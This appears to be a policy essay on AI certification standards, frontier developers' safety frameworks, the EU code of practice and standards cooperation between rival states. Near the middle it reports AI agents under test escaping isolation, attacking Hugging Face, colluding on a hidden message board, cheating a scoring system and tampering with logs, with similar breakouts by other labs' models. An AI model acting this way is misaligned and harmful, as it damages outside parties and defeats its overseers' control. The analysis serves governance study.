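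Some qualities of a system, which economists call credence attributes, become apparent only over many observations. A rejected job applicant can't tell from one rejection whether the hiring software is biased, but a certifier with thousands of decisions could. Only inside information can reveal other qualities, such as whether a developer tested its system thoroughly before release. The paper calls these Potemkin attributes, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Most of what safety researchers want to know about a lab is of this kind, so in principle certification suits their purpose well.

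How much a buyer learns from a certificate depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 of 100 AI vendors test their systems properly. A good auditor certifies 36 of those 40 and mistakenly certifies 6 of the other 60. A buyer who picks a certified vendor at random has an 86% chance (36 out of 42) of getting one that tests properly. A poor auditor who relies on the vendors' own paperwork certifies the same 36 vendors but also 48 that don't test properly. The buyer's chance falls to 43%, barely better than the 40% chance without certificates.

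Cihon and colleagues suggested several ways to avoid the second situation. Auditors should be qualified and independent, gather their own evidence and check repeatedly. The process shouldn't be so burdensome that good companies stay away. Failing should have serious consequences, which requires customers who notice and care. A company is also more likely to follow the rules in earnest if it has made the rules' aims part of its own strategy.

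A certificate can also mislead when every audit is accurate, because the criteria may not achieve their purpose. The paper describes three ways this can happen:

- The criteria may ignore local conditions or go out of date, as when a scheme requires a particular dataset after a better one has appeared.
- They may solve one problem by creating another. An AI system might need so much extra computing power to meet a performance target that it harms the environment.
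- They may be so rigid that a company can't use a better solution of its own.

ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids excessive rigidity by letting each lab set its own risk criteria. But a lab whose criteria are too lax can be certified without cheating, and a buyer who takes the certificate as a sign that the lab's models are safe will be wrong.

The methods available to auditors were also immature in 2021. The most developed covered documentation, such as records of what data a developer used. Methods for verifying fairness, transparency, safety and security were still being developed. The paper therefore recommended that certification schemes emphasise things of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and update their technical criteria as the technology changed. Ethics training is easy to verify and won't soon be obsolete, but it doesn't show that a particular model can't help someone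 build a weapon.

### Who holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001

The 2021 paper found that existing and proposed AI schemes certified systems, people and organisations, but none certified management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, filled that gap.

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, describing itself as the first major cloud provider to do so. It passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, says Anthropic gained the first certificate in January 2025, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. The guide also lists IBM's Granite family of language models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore as certified.

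A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, who in turn check the companies. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard with extra requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. That November, BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body and a large seller of certification, became the first certifier the UK's accreditation service had approved for this work. The Dutch accreditation body had also approved it. AWS and Anthropic received their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Those certificates still had some value because general rules for auditing management systems already existed, but buyers had less reason to assume that two auditors would judge the same company alike.

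Annual follow-up audits are also infrequent for companies that release several models a year. An auditor who checks a management system every November may learn about a risky decision made in January only from the company's own records.

The ISO Survey, the main international count of certificates, first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the surveyed standards at the end of 2025. The three largest standards, on quality, the environment, and health and safety at work, account for about 2.95 million, which leaves about 330,000 for all the others, including ISO/IEC 42001. The smaller standards already in the survey had about 271,000 certificates in 2024. Unless that total fell, ISO/IEC 42001 and the other standard added in 2025,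 on legal compliance, had fewer than about 70,000 certificates combined, and the AI standard's share could be far smaller.

ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, shows how long a standard can take to spread. It was first published in 2005 and took 12 years to reach nearly 40,000 certificates. Global STD lists 96,709 certificates for 2024, covering almost 180,000 sites, up from 47,291 certificates for 2023. The true number may not have doubled in a year, because certificates for the environmental standard reportedly rose by 125% over the same period and those for health and safety by 193%. This suggests that the survey counted more of the certificates that already existed. Even so, the security standard has clearly spread since Cihon wrote. ISO/IEC 42001 was just two years old at the end of 2025, so comparing it with the security standard would be of little use in predicting how widely the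 AI standard will be used in a decade.

Certificates are also unevenly distributed, as the 2024 figures for the three largest standards show.

| Standard | Certificates worldwide | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality | 1,474,118 | 651,851 (44%) | 28,783 (2.0%) |
| ISO 14001, environment | 676,232 | 381,019 (56%) | 5,343 (0.8%) |
| ISO 45001, health and safety at work | 542,527 | 355,480 (66%) | 2,427 (0.4%) |

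The United States does somewhat better on information security, with 4,260 certificates, or 4.4% of the total. This pattern matters because many of the leading AI developers are American. The security standard had reached 159 countries by 2017, but a standard that widespread can still be uncommon among firms in the country where it is needed most. The number of certificates is only a rough guide, since a single certificate may cover a small consultancy or a cloud service with millions of users. Certifying all of the five or six leading developers for their frontier research would matter more to Cihon's argument than tens of thousands of certificates for ordinary businesses.

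### Whether certified companies behave more safely

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are too recent for decade-long studies of companies, but research on older standards can suggest what to expect. Cihon and colleagues were fairly optimistic about that research. They cited studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001 were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. Studies of the ISO 9000 quality standards had found something similar.

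Certified companies may have more of the practices, and the practices may go with lower pollution, without certification itself reducing pollution. Companies that already cared about the environment might be more willing to apply for a certificate. The better studies try to allow for this, and their results for ISO 14001 are mixed, as described earlier.

The 83-country study described earlier has the same problem. According to Fiction Talk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), which reproduces a press release, a 1% increase in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a fall of about 9%. The Standards Council of Canada, which led the project, had an interest in the result,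 and the announcement came on the day ISO launched a new edition of the standard, though neither fact makes the result wrong.

Some older research is encouraging for AI. Several studies found that companies with higher revenues tended to follow certified practices more fully because they could afford to, and frontier developers have the money to run a serious management system. But companies often mix real changes with symbolic ones, even within one scheme. A lab could thoroughly reform how it handles customer data, do the minimum on dangerous capabilities, and hold one certificate for both. Compulsory schemes generally have higher compliance, though voluntary ones can be more cost-effective.

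Pollution is also much easier to study than catastrophic risk. A factory emits something every day, and a researcher can measure whether the amount falls after certification. Severe AI accidents are rare. Suppose certification cut a lab's annual chance of one from 2% to 1%. Over five years, the expected total would be half an accident for ten certified labs and one for ten uncertified labs. The actual result might easily be none in either group, or one in the certified group and none in the other. A count of accidents would therefore almost certainly fail to reveal the benefit of certification, even though that benefit could be very valuable.

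Researchers could instead check whether newly certified labs test models earlier, delay more releases after bad results or report more near misses than before. The frameworks and reports that the American states require will make some of this public. More reported near misses could mean that a lab had become more dangerous or that its staff had become more honest, so researchers would also need access to the lab's internal records.

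## Safety rules for the most advanced AI written outside the standards bodies

In the 2022 forum discussion, Cihon warned that standards usually spread the leaders' practices instead of changing them. He suggested that people worried about controlling advanced AI might set up their own standards body.

If he was right about the usual pattern, the first serious rules for frontier AI should have come from the leading developers or people close to them, and standards bodies should have followed. That is roughly what happened. Companies began publishing their own safety frameworks in 2023, two governments persuaded more companies to do so in 2024, and the EU had a code of practice by July 2025. The American standards committee started recruiting experts for a frontier AI framework only in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked another company, and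 it was unclear whether any existing AI rules covered this.

### Whether standards help careful developers

The commenter in the 2022 discussion who feared that standards would hold back careful developers also doubted that such developers needed them. The commenter argued that a developer serious about safety would have to take precautions beyond anything a committee had agreed on, so working through the sub-clauses would only distract its staff.

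Another participant, who worked on standards, replied by citing the web, where shared standards let people open the same page in any major browser. A sceptic answered that web protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers had to patch afterwards, and that this was a poor model for controlling AI. The reply was that perfect security is impossible, and that encryption standards have made ordinary messaging safer because so many people examine and repair the same design.

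Web standards are a weak comparison, since a browser maker gains nothing by ignoring them. Encryption standards are a better one, but encryption experts already had methods that worked. A third participant, who expected less from standards, thought they would not explain how to make AI share human goals but might make it harder for a system to escape human control quickly, for example by restricting its internet access.

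The critic was right that a minimum standard can't make the most careful developer any safer. But that developer can exceed the minimum, and it benefits if the standard restrains careless rivals. Whether the rules slow it down depends on how burdensome the precautions are and who else has to take them.

### The developers' own frameworks

Private promises about AI safety predate Cihon's report. In 2017, some 1,300 AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar principles, which included a call for teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Cihon thought such statements could influence people who later worked on formal standards, but the statements had no built-in way to spread or be enforced.

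The frontier safety frameworks are much more specific. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter precautions at each higher level. OpenAI published a first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

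The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of company leaders oversees the process and recommends which safeguards to use.

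These frameworks contain much of what Cihon wanted from a safety standard, including tiers of risk, tests to place a model in a tier, and precautions for each one. The Critical threshold even applies to research, which he had expected to be the hardest area to reach. A published framework also shows outsiders the limits a company says it will observe, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to publish these. But Cihon wanted every lab to use the same tiers, and each company wrote its own. He also wanted outside verification, which a framework includes only if the company chooses to.

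Rules that a company writes for itself are also hard for outsiders to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had used the model's safety report to try to clarify what it meant.

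An ISO committee might have caught the problem earlier, because it has to respond to every comment on a draft. Committees also produce vague wording, sometimes on purpose, but an organisation that has to follow an ISO standard can't decide on its own what the wording means when it documents its next product.

### From Seoul to the EU code

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had agreed to safety commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

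Few of the 16 companies had published a framework before then. The Seoul commitments therefore spread a practice from the leading companies to others, which was the role Cihon had assigned to standards in 2022. This happened within seven months of the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. But nobody could enforce the commitments, and each company still chose its own thresholds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took longer and has more legal weight. The EU put broad duties in the AI Act and left the detail to a code because very specific rules for a fast-moving technology can become obsolete before they apply, as interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code, and about a thousand companies, academics and other participants could comment. The work began at the end of September 2024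 and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

Markus Anderljung of GovAI, whom Cihon had especially thanked for help with the 2019 report, was one of the experts leading the work on safety. He belonged to the small circle behind the early argument, and he helped write rules for frontier AI through a group the Commission had set up rather than through ISO.

Separate groups of authors wrote the code's three chapters, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It asks them to define risk tiers based on what a model can do, test the model, reduce the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to report serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every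 four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. WilmerHale's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025) notes that breaking the Act's rules for these models can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher. Signatories can expect fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while other companies must prove their compliance by other means. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two labs, the fine would penalize skipping the procedure and the lighter oversight would reward following it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the early signatories.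 Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

| Rules | Who wrote them | How long it took | What they share with the 2019 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from September 2023 | Each developer | No outside vote needed; OpenAI replaced its first version after 16 months | Risk tiers, capability tests and precautions, but different ones at each company |
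| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments, in agreement with the companies | Under seven months from the previous summit | A promise to set risk thresholds and to stop if a model exceeds them |
| EU code, safety chapter, July 2025 | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | Just over nine months | Risk tiers, tests, precautions and incident reports, with a regulator able to check |
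| A typical ISO/IEC standard | Experts nominated mainly by national bodies | About three years | ISO/IEC 42001 has some of the checklist but no shared tiers |

The comparison makes the faster processes look better than they should, because a company doesn't need the consent of 40 countries to adopt a policy, and the EU's experts could borrow from frameworks that developers had already tried. None of the three sets of rules includes a single way of measuring every advanced system, which was Cihon's second prototype, because each developer still chooses most of its own tests.

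The EU also intends its code to be temporary. WilmerHale calls it a transitional tool, and under the Act companies can rely on it until a harmonised standard replaces it. European standards bodies may therefore still write the detailed rules for frontier models eventually, and they would have several years of others' work to build on.

### Public money for testing

Whereas Cihon had mainly asked researchers and companies for their time, Arnold and Toner (2021) asked the US government for money in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for CSET. They pointed out that there was no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a real system for accident risk, and they wanted federal agencies to help develop both. They also wanted Congress to fund a National AI Testbed, which NIST would build. This digital platform would provide shared datasets, code and test environments that companies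 and public bodies could use to check whether their systems were safe and reliable.

Arnold and Toner divided accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance, the same three categories as Cihon's checklist, and illustrated them with invented stories. In one, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that make the chips, leaving the packaging line with nothing to package. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most such failures before a system entered use, but warned that even rigorous tests could not find them all.

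The government met part of the request. A defence law passed shortly before the brief had already required NIST to write a risk management framework, which it published in January 2023. In 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how well AI models withstand attacks. Dioptra resembles part of the proposed testbed, but it is much less than a national platform for stress-testing whole systems.

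Most of the new public testing capacity came from the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies with their own technical staff. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by August 2024 Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes too. The British institute published Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Arnold and Toner had imagined a platform that anyone could use, but governments mostly built teams of experts who could examine a few important models. That is probably more useful for frontier AI and less useful for a hospital buying diagnostic software.

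Both institutes have since changed their names. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre now also runs an initiative on standards for AI agents. The British institute was still a respected source of research on what models can do in July 2026, when Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recommended it to American policymakers. (This is Mackenzie Arnold, not the Zachary Arnold of the 2021 brief.)

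In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* set out three ways for the institutes to turn their expertise into standards:

- Institutes in the countries that had signed a declaration at the Seoul summit could write standards together. They would have plenty of expertise and could move quickly, but other countries might not accept the results. This route would suit safety thresholds for frontier models.
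- The United States and China could negotiate standards, with or without other countries, on subjects such as plans for responding to incidents.
- The institutes could advise their national standards bodies on the work of SC 42. The results would have the most international support, but would take the longest.

The first option resembles Cihon's idea of writing a standard privately and then transferring it to ISO, except that governments would write the standard. The paper suggested that the institutes could submit their finished standards to SC 42. It acknowledged that most of them would need a wider mandate and more staff, since only the American institute's tasks clearly included standards.

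The paper is less convincing about which subjects suit which route. It gives shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of a subject for the slow, inclusive route. Yet it also reports that NIST thought interpretability needed more basic science before anyone standardised it. SC 42, which the paper describes as having many members and little AI expertise, seems a poor place to settle an unsolved research problem.

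### Turning private rules into formal standards

Cihon noticed in 2019 that private tools were already serving as standards. Microsoft, for example, used datasheets across the company to record what was in its datasets and how they might be biased. He expected private standards like this to have trouble spreading worldwide unless a company or group took them to an international body. Companies smaller than Microsoft could do this too. A consortium of them got a document format through ISO before Microsoft did the same with its rival format, Open XML.

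In 2022 he named a possible vehicle, the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Linux Foundation. It gives groups a ready-made legal structure for writing specifications, and JTC 1 lets it submit finished ones directly to a vote. In 2020 it used this route for OpenChain, a specification for how companies should manage compliance with open-source licences, which became ISO/IEC 5230. OpenChain is a better precedent for AI safety than C or PDF because it is a process standard. But companies had a commercial reason to want it, since a supplier's licensing mistake can become its customer's legal problem.

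Two early-stage projects could do something similar for frontier AI. One is the American committee's framework for frontier risks, though somebody would still have to take the result to ISO. The other is the separate standards body that OpenAI has been working on with Anthropic and Google. It is close to what Cihon proposed in 2022, but he envisioned a body that drew on people concerned about alignment, and the companies may have other priorities.

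One government's work is closer to becoming an international standard. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the testing standard that builds on Singapore's tools, has reached the drafting stage. It would bring part of Cihon's measurement prototype into ISO, but none of the thresholds in the company frameworks.

The American project may be too slow. If it takes the usual three years, it will finish in 2029, almost six years after Anthropic published its first framework. ISO also normally waits five years before revising a standard, whereas OpenAI began a second rewrite of its framework after less than three. By the time the standard is finished, the leading companies may have abandoned whatever it contains. It could still help companies that have no framework, which was all Cihon expected of most standards by 2022. Moving faster is also risky, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, because a hurried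 committee may standardise an approach that later loses to another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and put the agents in environments meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

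At OpenAI's request, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to beat a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

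This was large-scale reward hacking, and it happened at the stage where Arnold and Toner had hoped people would discover it. OpenAI's researchers did learn something alarming about their models from the test, but only after an outside company had been harmed.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own 37-page account, published the same day, covered a longer period. The outside report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI had managed the risk in the preceding months.

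One of the two models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). No customer was going to buy it or ask for a certificate, so it closely matches the gap that Cihon described in 2019.

### Which rules covered the test

ISO/IEC 42001 could have applied only if OpenAI had adopted it and chosen to include its research division. Even then, it would not have set a minimum level of isolation for the agents.

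OpenAI's own framework covered the test more directly, but only in part. Its High threshold governs deployment, and OpenAI was not deploying the prototype. Its stricter rule on development applies only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. In August OpenAI announced that a model called Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, but said Astra had played no part in the attack. If neither model in the July test had reached the Critical threshold, the framework's safeguards for development did not apply to them, although they were capable enough to break into another company.

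Only one of the three state laws on frontier AI, California's, was already in force. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as injuries. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met all these conditions. They wrote in July, before METR and Redwood reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. That finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet.

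They also found a flaw in the law's design. A developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the agents were deceptive or the risk of catastrophe has grown, but reports are meant to give the government that kind of information. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. Politico reported that the attack fell outside California's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

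The EU's rules may reach further. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code of practice, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks. But the Act exempts research. On one reading, it covers models that a company uses internally but not those built solely for research, nor does it cover testing before internal use. OpenAI's description of the prototype would help the company claim the exemption for that model, but not necessarily for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test.

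The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests, gave the office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess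 risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the Act covered this.

### What the developers changed

On 18 August, four weeks after revealing its part in the attack, OpenAI announced stricter procedures and said it would rewrite its framework. Four weeks is less than ISO and IEC normally allow for the vote on starting a project. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of one type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old framework contributed to this, since it had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model became Critical, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains. OpenAI said that the attack had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

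OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring is now required in its most capable training runs and adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This resembles the real-time monitoring in the fullest version of Cihon's safety standard, except that OpenAI does the monitoring itself.

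The 20% also quantifies the old worry about slowing down careful developers, since a rival that skipped the monitoring could do a fifth more training with the same computing power. OpenAI opposed California's original law but later asked the state for a stricter one. It may have wanted to show leadership under public scrutiny, as one participant in the 2022 discussion had predicted leading companies would. It would also benefit if its competitors faced similar costs.

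Meta and Anthropic both reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so at least three leading developers now have a reason to want a common rule on containing agents during tests. The rule would have to require evidence that the isolation works, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had intended to keep them off it.

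## Whether standards helped rival states coordinate

The developers that reported breakouts in July 2026 were all American. If they agreed on a rule for containing agents, it would not apply to a Chinese lab running the same kind of test. Cihon hoped international standards could also help with this, by giving rival states rules they had written together.

Other early authors also wanted states to coordinate through standards, but not always the same states. CSET researchers Imbrie and Kania wanted the United States, China and Russia to work together on some safety measures. In another CSET report, Imbrie and co-authors wanted democracies to set the rules and draw other countries in.

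The United States and China have both worked in SC 42 since it began, and the committee has given them a shared vocabulary. None of its published standards limits how dangerous a model may be. The two governments' clearest agreement on a dangerous use of AI, which concerns nuclear weapons, came from talks between their presidents.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Countries coordinate when they recognise that they share a view, or pursue the same goal in parallel. They collaborate when they pursue it jointly. Drafting a standard in a committee is therefore collaboration. If an American lab and a Chinese lab later follow the standard at home, they are coordinating, even if they never communicate.

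### Trust between rivals

Cihon expected trust to grow in stages, as each standard that rivals adopted gave them a common framework for the next agreement. He pointed to nuclear test bans as well as the ozone treaties. States first agreed on something modest, such as a definition or a way of measuring, and later accepted rules with enforcement.

Negotiators can also save work by citing an existing standard in a treaty. For example, the International Maritime Organization's treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards. A future AI treaty could require an ISO test in the same way.

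These precedents are weaker than they look, because the early steps were already agreements between governments. By contrast, an American "yes" vote in SC 42 comes from ANSI, a private organisation, and does not commit the US government to anything. Agreement on a measurement is also weak evidence that a country will accept a limit, since two countries can both measure missile range in kilometres without giving up any missiles.

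Trust can still matter when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. Cihon did not model this, but the earlier game between two labs shows how it could work. Suppose two states play that game every year, with probability *q* of continuing after each year, and each follows the safety procedure until the other skips it, then skips it forever. A state that always follows the procedure gets 3 points a year, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *q*). A state that always skips it gets 4 points in the first year and 1 in each later year, for an expected total of 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Following the procedure is at least as good as skipping it if *q* is at least one third.

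States that expect to keep dealing with each other can cooperate without an outside enforcer if each can tell when the other cheats. A standard can help by defining what counts as cheating, but it doesn't show what happens in a secret laboratory.

Imbrie and Kania applied similar reasoning to armed forces in a policy brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. They feared that governments would rush untested AI into service to gain an advantage. One example was Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. A CSET article based on the same work describes a hypothetical case in which the drone loses its way and enters another state's waters.

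The article proposes starting with common definitions and greater openness about how each side develops military AI. Joint research could follow, for instance on how to verify the systems in self-driving cars. Experts acting unofficially would discuss problems such as reward hacking, and governments would support shared testing methods. Eventually the militaries could discuss testing and perhaps exchange some safety technology. The United States similarly offered during the Cold War to share the electronic locks it had developed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

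Shared tests could help rival militaries see whether a system reliably separates military from civilian targets, according to Gupta (2020) in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*. It would also help rivals to know before a crisis how each government weighs false alarms against missed threats, because a warning system that tolerates many false alarms could be very dangerous during one.

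### When safer weapons arrive sooner

Imbrie and Kania raised a serious objection to their own proposal. Safety work makes AI more reliable, so a rival may deploy military AI sooner and use it more effectively. If shared testing methods halved the chance of an accident each time an armed force used a system, but commanders then used it three times as often, the expected number of accidents would rise by half.

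Helping a rival government make a weapon system safer prevents accidents if that government would deploy the system even if it were unreliable, but speeds up the arms competition if the government is waiting for it to become reliable. Imbrie and Kania left for later research the question of how much governments care about reliability before they field a weapon, although their proposal largely depends on the answer.

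RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers non-technical subjects less likely than technical ones to help China develop and deploy AI. Its examples include risk management frameworks, lessons from running a safety institute, and "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities deserve greater concern. On this view, discussing when a model becomes too dangerous is less risky for rivals than discussing how to make it work properly. SC 42 has published methods for checking the robustness of neural networks but has not published any red lines.

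### Rules written by allies

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten initiatives for the United States and its allies. The ninth was to shape global norms and standards for AI. The allies would build on principles already agreed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and set up a permanent platform to coordinate their positions in international bodies. The report named SC 42 as one of these bodies.

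In the longer term, the allies would explore a common AI market, with shared tests and a scheme to certify companies that supported democratic values and privacy. Other countries that wanted the benefits of that market would have a reason to follow its rules. This mechanism doesn't require a rival's trust. It resembles Cihon's point about large markets, except that a group of allies would create the market deliberately.

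There was little evidence that governments wanted to cooperate on standards. CSET surveyed 60 officials, all from US allies and partners, and 15 replied. All 15 were very or extremely interested in working together on norms and standards. The report recommended Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Japan as the best partners for this work, although nobody from Canada, Ireland or Singapore had answered the survey.

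CSET chose the six partly by counting their embassies and the uses of words such as "safety" and "standards" in their national AI strategies. It also recorded whether each country had banned Huawei products, which it took as a sign of willingness to work with the United States. That criterion fits awkwardly with the choice of SC 42, whose chair was a senior director at Huawei when he was appointed.

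The same report recommended export controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips. Imbrie, who contributed to both CSET publications, evidently saw no contradiction between restricting a rival's access to chips and talking to it about safety. The United States did both with the Soviet Union, so the two can be combined, though the restrictions make the talks harder.

### Where the two ideas conflict

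Allies can agree on a position before a meeting and still negotiate honestly with everyone else, but the two approaches define success differently. Cihon considers a safety standard successful if rivals accept and follow it. *Agile Alliances* also calls for the standard to reflect liberal democratic values, and by that measure a text that China helped to weaken would be a failure.

How much political disagreement hinders cooperation on a standard depends on its subject. States do not need to agree about democracy to write a test of whether an AI agent can get out of an isolated computer, but China would have little reason to help write a certificate for companies that support democratic values. Putting both into one programme could make the Chinese government suspicious of the test as well.

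The chip controls can also weaken the incentive to cooperate in the repeated game. A state cooperates because it expects future benefits from the relationship, so it has less to lose by cheating now if it thinks the other side is trying to hold it back permanently. American policymakers can reply that cheating with fewer chips is less dangerous, which may be true but is an argument for relying on control instead of trust.

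In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international organisation for AI with a patchwork of separate ones. A central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but it could also be slow and brittle, and it might have to weaken its rules to persuade enough countries to join. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork, and expected the patchwork to last for the time being.

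Membership is central to the disagreement. SC 42 includes China, the United States and dozens of other members, so it tends to produce rules they can all accept. A group of allies could set stricter rules, but these would not directly bind the rival that worries it most. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected both kinds of institution to coexist, some open to every state and others only to like-minded ones. That forecast is sensible, but it doesn't settle which kind should deal with the most dangerous systems.

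### What China wanted from standards

Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who also commented on drafts of Cihon's report, was among the first to explain China's policy to English-speaking readers. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) analysed a white paper on AI standards that the Chinese government issued in January 2018. CESI, a state institute, led the work on the white paper, and more than two dozen companies, universities and associations contributed, including the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

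China wanted standards that would earn its companies patent royalties and help firms combine their data and systems. Officials also wanted to prevent accidents that might turn the public against AI. National prestige mattered too, because China had missed the chance to help write the rules of the early internet and did not want that to happen again. According to a popular Chinese saying, the best companies write standards, while lesser ones develop technology or make products.

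The white paper listed 23 standards that China needed urgently, and it treated safety and ethics as relevant to every layer of AI technology. But the Chinese word it used, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. An American researcher might read the word as a promise to keep AI under human control when a Chinese official meant protecting a network from hackers, or meant both. Common definitions are useful because they can prevent such misunderstandings.

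Cihon emphasised the more welcoming parts of the white paper, which recommended that China work with other countries on universal principles and standards to ensure that AI was safe. CESI had also signed an agreement with the IEEE Standards Association in 2017 to promote international standards. However, companies and state institutes dominated the Chinese effort, and Ding and colleagues feared that its success would weaken the independent groups that took part in North American and European debates.

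Both readings were reasonable. A country can want safe products, royalties and prestige at once, and the same is true of the United States.

### Posts and votes in SC 42

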